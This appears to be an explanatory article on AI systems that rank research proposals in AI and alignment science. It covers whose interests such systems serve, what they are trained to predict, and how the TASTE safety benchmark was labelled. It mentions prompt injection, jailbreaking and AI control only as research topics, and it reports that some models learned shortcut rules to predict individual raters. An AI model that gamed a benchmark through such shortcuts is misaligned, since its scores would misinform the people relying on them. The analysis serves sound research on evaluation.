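# Whose interests an automated research prioritizer would serve in AI and alignment science

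## What an automated research prioritizer is and who has a stake in it

An automated research prioritizer is an AI system that scores, ranks or recommends research directions or proposals, and so influences which ones people pursue. Examples include a model that grades grant applications for a foundation, a recommender that suggests topics to a scientist, and an agent (an AI system that works through many steps on its own) that picks its next experiment inside a company. Research has always required choices, because there are more ideas than the available money, equipment and people can test. Review panels, programme officers and heads of laboratories have traditionally made them.

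People disagree about which research is most urgent in AI and in alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them under human control. The same computing power could be used to build a more capable product, test for dangerous behaviour or study whom a deployed system harms. An automated ranking favours some of these uses over others, even when nobody intended it to. A prioritizer's embedded priorities are the value judgements that come from how people design and configure it.

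### The parts of a prioritizer

Suppose a fund has $500,000, enough for one of three projects. An interpretability team proposes to trace a language model's internal computations to detect when it deceives users. A group of social scientists wants to test whether hiring tools mark down applicants from certain backgrounds. An engineering group has a method that would make a customer-service product give fewer wrong answers. The fund asks an AI system to rank the three projects.

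People usually choose the pool of candidate projects before the system runs. If a fund's call for proposals requires results within a year, a five-year study of how hiring tools shape careers never enters the ranking, and adjusting the scores later cannot add it.

The system also needs information about each candidate, which could be just an abstract or the full proposal with its budget and the applicants' publication records. A model can infer applicants' reputations from publication records, but without them it may miss real differences in competence. Whether to include these records therefore slightly affects how established laboratories rank against newcomers.

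The system's developers can train it only towards something measurable, such as later citations or experts' stated preferences. This prediction target stands in for a latent target, which is what the fund wants but cannot measure directly, such as importance.

Scoring turns the target into numbers. The system may grade each proposal against a rubric (a set of written criteria), or it may make pairwise comparisons, repeatedly picking the better of two proposals until the results form a ranking. Most funds use more than one criterion and more than one evaluator, so they need a rule for combining the scores. Averaging favors projects that every evaluator finds acceptable, while counting only the highest score favors projects that one evaluator finds outstanding, so switching rules could by itself change where the $500,000 goes.

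Finally, a person or an automated system commits the resources. A programme officer may treat the ranking as one opinion among several, or may approve whatever ranks highest. Inside a company, the resources are more often computing power or staff time than grants. This step heavily affects how much the ranking's built-in priorities matter, because a ranking doesn't serve anyone's interests if everyone ignores it.

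### Who could gain and who could lose

The three proposals touch at least seven groups, and the groups overlap.

- Model developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models, may supply the model that does the ranking while also having projects in the pool. They gain if outside money pays for reliability or safety work they would otherwise fund themselves. A study that exposes faults in their products could cost them sales, though it could also spare them a larger scandal later.
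- Employers that buy AI tools want the tools to work. The hiring study might show some of them that they have been rejecting good applicants, and might show others that they face lawsuits.
- Funders get a cheap and consistent reading of more proposals than their staff could manage. They risk spending their money on priorities they never chose.
- Users of AI products benefit directly from the engineering project and perhaps, less visibly, from the interpretability project.
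- The researchers in the ranking stand to win or lose grants, jobs and computing time. An unknown group might get a fairer reading from a machine than from a panel that has never heard of it, or it might lose out for reasons nobody can explain to it.
- The public includes people who never chose to use a hiring tool but whose applications pass through one. Where the money comes from taxes, the public also pays.
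- Future people would bear the worst of a catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. They cannot apply, rate proposals or complain, so their interests enter only through somebody else's estimate of them.

Commercial and public interests sometimes coincide. A product that gives fewer wrong answers benefits both the company and its customers, and a company may want an interpretability result as much as any charity does. The interests conflict when they favor different projects and only one can get the $500,000.

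### Carrying out a goal and helping to set one

Scientists already use AI heavily without letting it choose what to study. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi distinguishes execution-level systems, which search for answers to questions people have posed, from agenda-setting systems, which help decide which questions, hypotheses or experiments deserve attention. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, is an execution-level system. Researchers had already decided that protein structures were worth knowing, and AlphaFold made finding them much faster.

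One of Khosrowi's examples is SciMuse, Gu and Krenn's system, which uses a language model to suggest research ideas. Over a hundred research group leaders from Germany's Max Planck Society rated how interesting they found 4,400 of its suggestions, and gave nearly a quarter a 4 or 5 out of 5. Gu and Krenn then trained other models to predict such ratings, and suggested that national funding agencies might find methods like these useful. If agencies adopted them, the methods would help decide which research gets funded, as well as suggest ideas to researchers.

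Such systems try to estimate pursuitworthiness, meaning whether a line of research is worth pursuing, judged before its results are known. Khosrowi gives no formula for it. At one point he asks readers to imagine that it is a measurable quantity everyone agrees on, but adds that this "of course is rarely true".

People rarely agree on this judgement, because it combines a forecast with a value judgement. The forecast covers whether the project will succeed and what would follow if it did. The value judgement is about how much those consequences matter. The table gives invented figures for the fund's three projects. All three evaluators accept the same chances of success, but they differ in how much they would value success on a scale from 0 to 100. Each score is the chance of success multiplied by that value.

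| Project | Chance of success | Evaluator who puts catastrophic risk first | Evaluator who puts present harms first | Evaluator who answers for a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 20% | value 100, score 20 | value 20, score 4 | value 15, score 3 |
| Biased hiring tools | 70% | value 20, score 14 | value 60, score 42 | value 10, score 7 |
| Product reliability | 60% | value 10, score 6 | value 20, score 12 | value 80, score 48 |

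Each evaluator picks a different winner even though they agree on the facts. A disagreement about facts can also change the result. If the evaluator who puts catastrophic risk first comes to think that the interpretability project has a 10% chance of success instead of 20%, its score falls to 10 and the hiring study wins, though the evaluator's values haven't changed. A good record of how often such projects succeed would help settle this kind of factual dispute but would do little to resolve differences in values.

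Real cases are more complicated than the table. The value of 100 for interpretability is partly a forecast, because it depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether the method would help prevent one. Multiplying chance by value is also a choice. It counts a one-in-five chance at a great benefit as equal to the certainty of a benefit a fifth as large, and a cautious funder might prefer the certain benefit. If a system prints only the final score, its users can't see the forecast or the choice behind it.

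Khosrowi finds that developers often treat predictions about future research as recommendations. A system may correctly predict that scientists will soon connect two ideas, perhaps because well-funded institutions already work on both, but that does not show that they should. It is also a mistake to assume that a connection deserves exploring because nobody would otherwise explore it. He argues that a recommendation is a good intervention in science only if people know which values it rests on, the research community accepts those values, and following the recommendation actually promotes them.

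Khosrowi doubts that the problem can be solved neatly by having people state their values and the machine find the best projects given those values. Researchers often discover what they care about as the work goes on; much of the concern with fairness in machine learning, for instance, arose only as the field advanced. Users may not be able to see what other values a system has acquired in training, and scientists in a hurry to publish may accept its recommendations without reflection. He also objects that most existing systems gave users no way to state their values. A fund can now write its priorities into a language model's instructions, which largely answers that objection but not the others.

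How much they matter depends on what one thinks science is for. If its aim is simply more knowledge, and machines turn out to be better at finding efficient routes to it, Khosrowi allows that machines should perhaps set much of the agenda. If the aim is knowledge that is significant in light of human interests, as the philosopher Philip Kitcher holds, people have to stay heavily involved in deciding what counts as significant. Khosrowi accepts that human panels also have hidden values and blind spots, but argues that automation standardizes such faults and spreads them more widely. He adds that automation may also make them easier to correct.

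### How far AI systems set research agendas today

Most of the evidence from leading AI companies describes agents carrying out research that people have chosen. METR, which measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, assessed agents inside four frontier labs in a report covering February and March 2026. According to Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, that assessment found no evidence that any of the four labs relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

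Company accounts from later in the year mostly agree. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, reports that agents work 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organisation, but that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. That fraction can understate planning's influence, because a ranking of ten projects takes up a few hundred words and could redirect more computing power than a hundred thousand lines of code. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, while the company still described humans as central to AI development.

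Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example of how people and AI divided research work in April 2026. Agents based on Anthropic's model Claude worked on an open alignment problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had supplied the target, in the sense used here, by choosing the problem and writing the scoring rubric.

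Models seem to be getting better at smaller choices of research direction. Anthropic asked models to suggest the next step at 129 points in real research sessions where a researcher had gone off course. A judge model that could see how each session ended rated the best model's suggestion above the human's in 64% of cases. Because Anthropic picked points where the human's choice had room for improvement, the figure tracks progress between models but does not show that they have better judgment than researchers in general.

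On a Google DeepMind podcast in November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of the company's Gemini models, described agents that control part of its computing power. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, writes that these agents choose which experiments to run for the next Gemini model and manage the budgets for them, and that the company has not disclosed how much computing power they control. Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, gives a similar account but draws on the same interview, so it adds little support. If these accounts are right, agents at one leading lab now make budget decisions of a kind that METR did not find in the spring. The agents still appear to work towards people's goal of a better Gemini, which puts them somewhere between Khosrowi's two roles.

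Kanke's rTaste study of October 2026 tested whether agents are good at such choices. Kanke gave six current models seven new papers on language processing. Each model worked once as a single researcher and once as a team. It proposed five small experiments per paper, forecast whether each would pass a threshold it had set in advance, and ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing. A separate AI system then attempted every experiment, and three auditing models judged the results. The design thus covers low-ranked experiments too, whereas in ordinary research nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have shown.

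The judging models rated 194 of the agents' 415 proposed experiments sound, valuable and new, although only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that was not obvious. The agents were less successful at ranking their proposals. An agent's top-ranked experiment matched the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick, but the experiment it had written down first did about as well. The top-ranked experiment was ahead by 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 points behind to 15 ahead. The agents tended to write obvious follow-ups first and then rank experiments in roughly the order they had written them. Top-ranked experiments also passed their thresholds more often than bottom-ranked ones, 47% against 29%. A lab that used such rankings to allocate computing power might therefore come to favour safe, predictable experiments without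 anyone having decided that it should.

These results call for some caution because models supplied all the judgements of quality, and two of the three auditors were also among the models under study. The auditors' favourite is therefore not a human standard of good research. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, and might rank more carefully if a budget depended on their rankings. Kanke cites one comparison with human experts, the TASTE benchmark of AI safety proposals, on which automated judges matched expert preferences little better than chance.

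The models also differed in the kind of research they proposed. Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, produced two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way, and they set themselves stricter tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed closer to the paper, but the reviewing models more often recommended a larger follow-up study for their proposals. Agents' rankings agreed more with those of models from the same company than with those from other companies. A lab or fund that chooses a model to rank research is therefore also choosing, to some degree, what kind of research will rank highest.

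## What the system is trained to predict

The fund choosing between three projects wants to know which is most important, but a system has to learn from what people have recorded, such as how often researchers cited a paper, which journal accepted it or whether its method beat earlier ones. Two systems built on the same language model can rank the same proposals differently because their developers trained them to predict different records.

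Developers can also ask people directly for their preferences. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this with experienced safety researchers, and *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did it for one researcher at a time. Records of past research are much cheaper to collect than stated preferences and far more numerous.

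### Citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained one model to compare papers and then used it to train a second model to propose ideas. Their method, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback, rewards a model for its better outputs so that it produces more like them, and citations serve as the community's feedback. The researchers define a paper's potential impact as its expected total citations over all future years. Under that definition, a finding that prevents an accident but that few researchers cite has little potential impact.

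The training data come from 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to 2024. Older papers and papers in busy fields collect more citations whatever their merits, so Tong and colleagues matched papers from the same narrow subject category and a similar date. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. For example, a paper with 100 citations could be paired with one that had 60, but not with one that had 75. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics and about 10% from computer science. The model sees each paper's title, abstract and publication date, and is trained to predict which of the two has more citations.

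A common way to learn from such comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every item a score. If papers A and B have scores a and b, the probability that A wins is

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that A will win about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the pairwise loss, −ln P(winner beats loser), which is large when the model assigned the actual winner a low probability.

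Tong and colleagues did not use this loss. Their model, Scientific Judge, reads both papers, writes out some reasoning and answers A or B, without scoring either paper. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model makes eight attempts at each pair, and the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. If six attempts are right, the algorithm makes answers like those six slightly more likely and answers like the two wrong ones less likely, giving each wrong attempt three times the weight of a right one. Because the model doesn't score papers, its preferences may be inconsistent. It could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which can't happen with Bradley-Terry scores because they put all the papers in a single ranking.

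The table shows results for the version built on Qwen3-30B, an openly available language model. The model was given each pair of papers in both orders and had to answer correctly both times to get credit, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Before citation training | After citation training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
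| Citations, biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

These figures are high for a model given little more than an abstract, but the tests left out close calls. In the main test, the more-cited paper in each pair had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. Each conference pair matched a paper from the top tenth of reviewers' scores with one from the bottom tenth. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a strong general model, reached 81.6% on the main test without any citation training, so that training matters less for a fund that can already use such a model.

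The results fit two explanations for the model's success on reviewers' scores and online attention. Good research may do well by every measure, or work on topics that many people already follow may score higher on all three. The results also don't show how well the model would rank the fund's three projects, because the citation tests compared papers only within a field, and the fund has to compare a study of hiring tools with a study of a language model's internals.

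The second model, Scientific Thinker, receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes eight follow-up ideas. A smaller version of Scientific Judge compares each idea with the other seven. An idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, so winning five of seven earns about 0.71. Scientific Thinker is instructed to propose an idea with "high academic value and potential impact", but the judge is instructed only to predict which of two ideas would have the higher citation count. Predicted citations therefore determine the reward, although the latent target is academic value.

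After training, the larger Scientific Thinker beat its untrained version on 81.5% of seed papers. When an untrained judge supplied the rewards, it won on 73.0%, so the judge's citation training accounts for only part of the gain. Three other language models picked the winners by answering the same question about citations, and nobody carried out the ideas. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to write abstracts that other models predict researchers will cite.

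Citations carry useful information, since researchers often cite work because they have built on it. Training the system to predict citations favours researchers in areas where many others are publishing and could cite them. The public gains when those researchers are working on something it needs. Citations give no direct weight to users, or to job applicants screened by a hiring tool, because these people don't write papers.

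### Speed of citation

*TastyBench* uses a faster signal, citation velocity. It fits a straight line, citations = a + bt, to the citations a paper has collected by time t, and ranks papers by the slope b. Its developers wanted to know whether AI models could choose projects that speed up AI progress, and they chose citation velocity because it favours improvements to algorithms that many other teams can quickly adopt.

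The developers started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations, and followed them for 15 months. They kept only the 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, and other models compared the ideas in pairs. The developers turned these comparisons into a ranking and measured how well it correlated with a ranking by citation velocity.

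Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. Gemini scored only 0.525 even when it could read the papers' introductions and methods, which often hint at the results. Scientific Judge did much better, but on the easier task of telling popular papers from neglected ones. Its test pairs had wide gaps in citations, while the 38 papers all addressed the same kind of problem and had all found an audience, so the three models had to predict which successful papers would spread fastest. These models are also about a year old, and with 38 papers and no human comparison, the test is weak evidence about whether researchers would do better.

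The developers call the target flawed. It may measure access to computing power or the authors' prestige, and it includes only papers whose experiments succeeded. Compared with total citations, citation speed also favors results that others can use at once. A company that wants a better product within a year has good reason to value such results, as does a safety team working against a deadline, but a researcher whose study needs five years of observations cannot score well after 15 months.

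### Resemblance to later papers

A system can also learn to propose what researchers will do next. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models a research question and up to five earlier papers, and asked for a full proposal. They trained the models on 2024 papers from three large machine-learning conferences and tested them against the same conferences' 2025 papers.

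To compute the Future Alignment Score, software first finds the ten later papers whose text is closest to the proposal. A language model then rates how well the proposal matches each one, and the highest rating becomes the score. A proposal therefore needs only one close match to score well, and it gains nothing extra if fifty teams had the same idea.

For training data, Wang and colleagues had a language model reconstruct proposals that might have preceded published papers, along with reasoning that could have led to those proposals. Training on this data raised the average score of the largest model they tested from 63.0 to 69.7. They also ran two checks that didn't depend on resemblance. In the first, graduate students with reviewing experience compared 60 of the model's proposals with proposals derived from real papers. They preferred the model's proposal 25 times and the paper's 25 times,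 with 10 ties. In the second, a coding agent carried out two of the model's proposals, and both methods improved on the baselines, though two projects are too few to show how often such proposals work.

The paper uses resemblance as a proxy for quality, while noting that it is an incomplete measure. The models learn how research questions tend to turn into conference papers. That helps researchers who want to publish at those conferences, and it might help a funder predict what work will happen without its funding. A funder that wants to support neglected work could even treat a high score as a reason to spend elsewhere.

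### Acceptance by journals and funders

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to citations because they arrive years after somebody has to decide whether to support a project, and because they depend on the journal's prestige and authors' networks. They instead trained models on which journal published the work, which is decided earlier.

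The study covered eight social sciences, with journals sorted into four tiers from exceptional to limited. In management, experts on the team assigned the tiers themselves. In the other fields, experts nominated journals and the team checked the nominations against journal rankings and citation measures, so citations still had an indirect influence through the list of journals. The team reduced each article to a pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, authors or journal. It then used about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches per field to fine-tune existing language models, which means training them further on a narrow task.

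The best model for each field picked the right tier from 55.0% of the time in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Guessing would be right 25% of the time in any field. In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members to judge pitches. The best model scored 59.2%, and the majority vote of the editors and board members scored 41.6%, excluding the 31 pitches out of 120 on which their votes tied.

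The model was better than the editors at recognizing what each tier of journal publishes, which doesn't prove that it judges research better. The right answer was the tier of the journal that had published the article, so an editor who thought a top journal had printed a dull idea, and said so, got the answer wrong. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they call the tier a proxy for a field's evaluation and not a measure of true quality.

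There is still a case for using a journal's record as the target. Individual reviewers agree with each other only slightly more than chance, but the record combines thousands of their decisions, which may cancel out some personal whims. It won't cancel out a preference that most reviewers share. The record also goes out of date. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on articles from after June 2025, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%.

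A funder could train a system on its own past awards in the same way. Its files would have one advantage over journal records, because they include rejected proposals. The system would learn what the funder's staff used to like, which suits a funder that is happy with its past choices and wants to make similar ones faster. Established researchers would probably gain as well, since their earlier work helped form the pattern of awards. Applicants proposing a kind of project the funder has never supported would start at a disadvantage.

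### Measured experimental results

The targets so far all depend on how other researchers respond to a piece of work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, instead tried to predict which of two methods would perform better in an experiment. They took both methods in each pair from the same conference paper, so that both had been tested under the same conditions. They compared each pair on at least three benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores, and the winner was the method that did better on most of them.

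The system is a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 pairs of research ideas, with a tool for searching earlier papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, while the general models of the time did no better than guessing. On 45 pairs about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five specialists, a difference of seven pairs. It also reached 63.6% on unpublished ideas from a separate study, which it could not have seen in training. The drop from 77% suggests that unpublished ideas are harder to judge than published ones, though this test covered only 35 ideas.

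Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found something similar with a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. Their 8-billion-parameter model picked the higher-scoring method 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A small laboratory could afford to run such a model, so this kind of forecasting need not be limited to the largest companies.

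Of all these targets, experimental results come closest to matters of fact. A method's score doesn't depend on who proposed it, so an unknown student's idea can win. Product developers and their customers both benefit when the benchmark measures something customers want. The value judgement lies in the choice of benchmark. Wen and colleagues give the example of jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. The better method is the one with the higher jailbreak success rate in a paper on attacks, but the lower rate in a paper on defences. A system can predict both results accurately without any information about which of them the world needs.

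The target also leaves out research that doesn't aim for a higher score. Wen and colleagues removed papers that aimed at "rethinking" or "understanding" a subject, and Mule and colleagues could include only problems that already had a leaderboard. Both choices make sense for predicting experiments, but a general prioritizer trained this way would have no examples of how to value a study of whether the field is measuring the right thing.

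### From a likely project to a worthwhile one

Researchers are more likely to pursue well-funded ideas, whatever their merits, and Khosrowi argues that other unwanted factors are also correlated with what a system is trained to predict. Whether researchers soon connect two ideas also depends on how easy the existing work is to find and whether the interested scientists know each other. The system has to learn all these influences to predict accurately. If two groups of experts have no contact, for instance, an accurate system will predict that they won't combine their knowledge soon, even though suggesting that they do so might be the most useful thing it could do.

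Unwanted correlates do the most damage when developers treat research that is likely to be done as research that should be done. Khosrowi quotes Krenn and colleagues, who hope for a program that "can predict and suggest meaningful research ideas", as if one task led naturally to the other. *TastyBench* does the same in one of its prompts. It asks a model which of two projects a researcher should pursue, then scores the answer by which paper gathered citations faster. A model that recommended the slower paper for a good reason would be marked wrong. Publication records also distort the training data by leaving out projects that failed or that nobody published, so a system trained on them can't learn what those projects were worth.

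Defenders of these systems can reply that a measurable target is at least open to inspection. Anyone can see that Scientific Judge predicts citations and debate whether it should, whereas a panel's members may not know why they prefer one proposal. Prestige, fashion and personal ties can also sway human panels. Developers can test a model for such influences in ways that would be hard with people. When Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, their system's accuracy held up. Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same computer scientist, from the same quarter and subject category, and their training still improved accuracy.

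The reply is a good one, but the tests are narrower than they may seem. The comparison within one scientist's work shows that Scientific Judge can make judgments without relying on differences in reputation. It doesn't show that the model is unaffected by signs of reputation or funding when they are present, such as the scale of the experiments an abstract describes. Developers can also test only for influences they have thought of.

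Inspection is harder still when a system gives no reasons, and the most accurate systems often don't. The accuracy of Mule and colleagues' model fell from 77.1% to 71.35% when it had to give an explanation. Wen and colleagues got 48.0% when they trained GPT-4.1 on its own explanations, against 77.0% when they trained it on the results alone. In management, Gong and colleagues got 40.3% from a model trained to reason before answering and 59.2% from the best model that only named a tier. A fund may therefore have to choose between a more accurate ranking and one it can question.

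Human panels share these faults, which is a reason to compare them with the system, and the system could do better. To make a system's faults easier to correct, Khosrowi asks developers to state their targets openly, to study which advantages, such as better access to funding, are associated with a high score, and to test how recommendations change when the target changes. A fund could easily run that test by ranking the same proposals once by predicted citations and once by predicted results. The decision to fund projects that ranked high on both lists would depend less on the choice of target.

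Researchers could test the factual part of this dispute by checking whether highly cited safety papers led to safer systems more often than neglected ones did. A strong link would make citations a more reasonable target. The check would not settle whether a fund should want what other researchers want, or how it should weigh their interest against the needs of people outside research.

### An unfashionable safety problem under each target

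A small team might want to study how people who supervise an AI system become less vigilant after years of almost no errors. The problem could matter a great deal if companies rely on human supervisors to catch rare and dangerous errors. But few researchers work on it, the study would be slow, and no standard benchmark exists.

A system trained on citations would probably rank the proposal low, because there are few people to cite the result. Matching papers by subject and date in training would prevent comparison with bigger fields, but not with more popular topics in the same field. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers collect few citations at first. A system trained on citation velocity would rank the project even lower, since the study might not produce its main finding before the counting stopped, and other teams couldn't add that finding to their software as they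 can a faster algorithm.

A proposal on a neglected problem might score better on resemblance to later papers than on citations. The resemblance score depends on the single closest match, so one other team publishing on the same problem would be enough, provided it published soon and at one of the conferences in the comparison. If nobody else took up the problem, the proposal would score poorly because of the neglect that made it worth funding.

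If the system were trained to predict acceptance, its rating of the proposal would depend on whose acceptance decisions the developers used. A model trained on decisions by psychology journals might rate a good question about human attention highly. One trained on decisions by machine-learning conferences, or on the past awards of a fund that had supported only technical work, would have few training examples in the proposal's favour.

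At first, the system would have no experimental results to use on how to keep supervisors alert. That could change if somebody built a test, perhaps by planting errors in an AI's work and counting how many the supervisors caught. The system could then compare two ways of keeping supervisors alert by their measured effects, even if few researchers cared about the subject. But building the first such test would itself be a research project, and because there would be no earlier scores to improve on, it would need to be funded for some other reason.

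## Whose expert judgements define good safety research

When a field has no useful record of citations, acceptances or test scores, a developer can ask experts to judge research proposals directly. The system then learns those experts' preferences, so its ranking depends on who they are, which proposals they read and what instructions they follow. Baig and colleagues described each of these choices in detail for TASTE, their benchmark of AI safety proposals. A benchmark doesn't allocate funding, but a lab that chose models for their agreement with these experts would build the experts' preferences into any prioritizer that used those models.

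### How ten researchers' opinions became 92 labels

The work began with 93 proposals for research projects in Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Staff at Anthropic, Redwood Research (a safety research organisation) and the UK government's AI Security Institute had written them. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and suggested questions that might have led to it. The team added some questions, discarded weak ones and ended with 45. One question concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. The questioner has defences that score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks after deployment, and asks what research would help.

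Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 short proposals for each question, and a mostly automated selection cut these to three per question, or 135 in all. Ten safety researchers from MATS, a safety research fellowship, and Constellation, an independent research centre, judged the proposals. They had between six months and four years of experience. Four raters read the three proposals for each question, scored them from 1 to 5, and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. They had about ten minutes per proposal for the whole process.

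The rubric asked each rater to judge ideas as a mentor choosing projects for the next group of fellows would. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 meant something a research fellow might suggest over lunch, and 5 meant an idea at the level of a full-time alignment researcher that would make a good post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. Raters had to penalise ideas that added nothing to well-known papers, but could overlook fixable details such as the choice of dataset. They were also asked to concentrate on topics where an experienced alignment researcher would agree with their preferences. This probably made the labels more consistent, but it discouraged raters from backing an idea that most of their colleagues would dismiss.

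The team then compared each rater's preferences with those of the two raters in the other discussion pair. The table shows how often they agreed about proposals written for the same question.

| Rater's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Agreement between raters started at 53%, little better than a coin toss, and discussion alone did not raise it. It reached 68% only in the comparisons, about a fifth of the total, where raters had talked and felt strongly confident. Agreement may have been low partly because the selection had left proposals of similar quality, since nearly three quarters of all scores were 2 or 3. Experts might agree much more often about proposals that differ widely in quality.

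For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one rater felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They included pairs written for different questions and let no proposal appear more than ten times, which left 92 pairs. They estimated human accuracy on this set at 77% by taking a score for each proposal from other raters who had not discussed it with the first rater, then checking whether those scores picked the same winner. On the 50 pairs where one other rater had scored both proposals, accuracy was 83%. It fell to about 70% when they removed the four proposals that appeared most often, so 77% is a rough estimate.

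### What the researchers disagreed about

The team recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, summarise 129 disagreements and assign each one a main cause.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different views of importance, tractability and novelty, or of how to weigh them | 21% |
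| One rater misread the proposal | 17% |
| One rater did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both raters found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how well proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

The 23% are close to disagreements about facts. An experiment could settle many of them, although usually not before a fund has to decide. Careful reading and a literature search could settle another 26%, the misreadings and the gaps in knowledge. More information could therefore, in principle, remove the cause of about half of the disagreements.

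The 21% doesn't separate disagreement about values from disagreement about how much of each quality a proposal has, so it can't be treated as the share due to values. Whether a small team can finish a project is mostly a forecast, and whether an idea is new depends on what other people have published. Importance is partly a forecast too, as it was for the fund's interpretability project. The clearest value judgement is how much of one quality a rater would give up for another.

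In one discussion, two raters considered a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model's behaviour. One liked it as a simple first step and had not seen papers on the subject. The other found it unoriginal and preferred a different proposal, citing research that jailbroken models sometimes lie. Neither persuaded the other to change the ranking. Their disagreement involved knowledge of earlier work, an empirical expectation and how much originality matters, but the method allowed only one main cause. The percentages are also best read as approximate because a single model wrote the summaries, helped devise the categories and applied them.

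The sample also limits which disagreements could occur. Every rater read technical safety proposals and used a rubric that assumed the goal was to make transformative AI go well. Nobody had to choose between testing a safety monitor and studying biased hiring tools, where researchers who study present harms might disagree sharply with those who study catastrophic risk. Values would probably matter more than they did here if a fund had a mixed pool of proposals.

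### One programme, a small community and confident raters

The Fellows Program influenced TASTE well beyond the original 93 proposals. Those proposals covered AI control (keeping systems safe even if they try to cause harm), scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study them). The team asked Opus 4.6 for new ideas that had to be useful to Anthropic, and excluded most research on models' internal computations because another team handled that. It then used similarity to the original proposals as a sign of quality when choosing which ideas to show the raters.

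None of the three projects competing for the fund's $500,000 would have got into this pool. The instructions ruled out the interpretability project, and the hiring study and the customer-service product were outside the programme's subjects. These restrictions make sense for a company choosing projects for its own fellows. The public may benefit too, since other developers can use published work on AI control, and a government institute helped write the original proposals. But another organisation might wrongly treat a high score on TASTE as proof of good judgement about safety research in general, and one company's division of labour between teams would then affect what other organisations count as good research.

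The raters came from a small, overlapping community in the UK and the US, and some had been through Anthropic's programme. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that ten people may not represent other safety researchers, and that raters sometimes judged work outside their expertise. Selecting for confidence narrowed the group further. One rater supplied 38 of the 92 labels, another supplied 27, and four of the ten supplied none. Other raters' scores served as a check on those labels, but a model could still do well on the benchmark mainly by predicting the preferences of the two most frequent raters.

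Some models seem to have tried this. When the team showed models examples of the raters' earlier scores, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, improved from 59% to 66%. Models given these examples often relied on simple rules about which techniques a particular rater favoured. One model's explanation for its prediction was that a rater marked down ideas that depended heavily on synthetic data. The team considered these rules flawed and left the examples out of the standard test. A prioritizer trained on the labels could still learn similar rules, and applicants would then lose points for using a method that one influential rater disliked.

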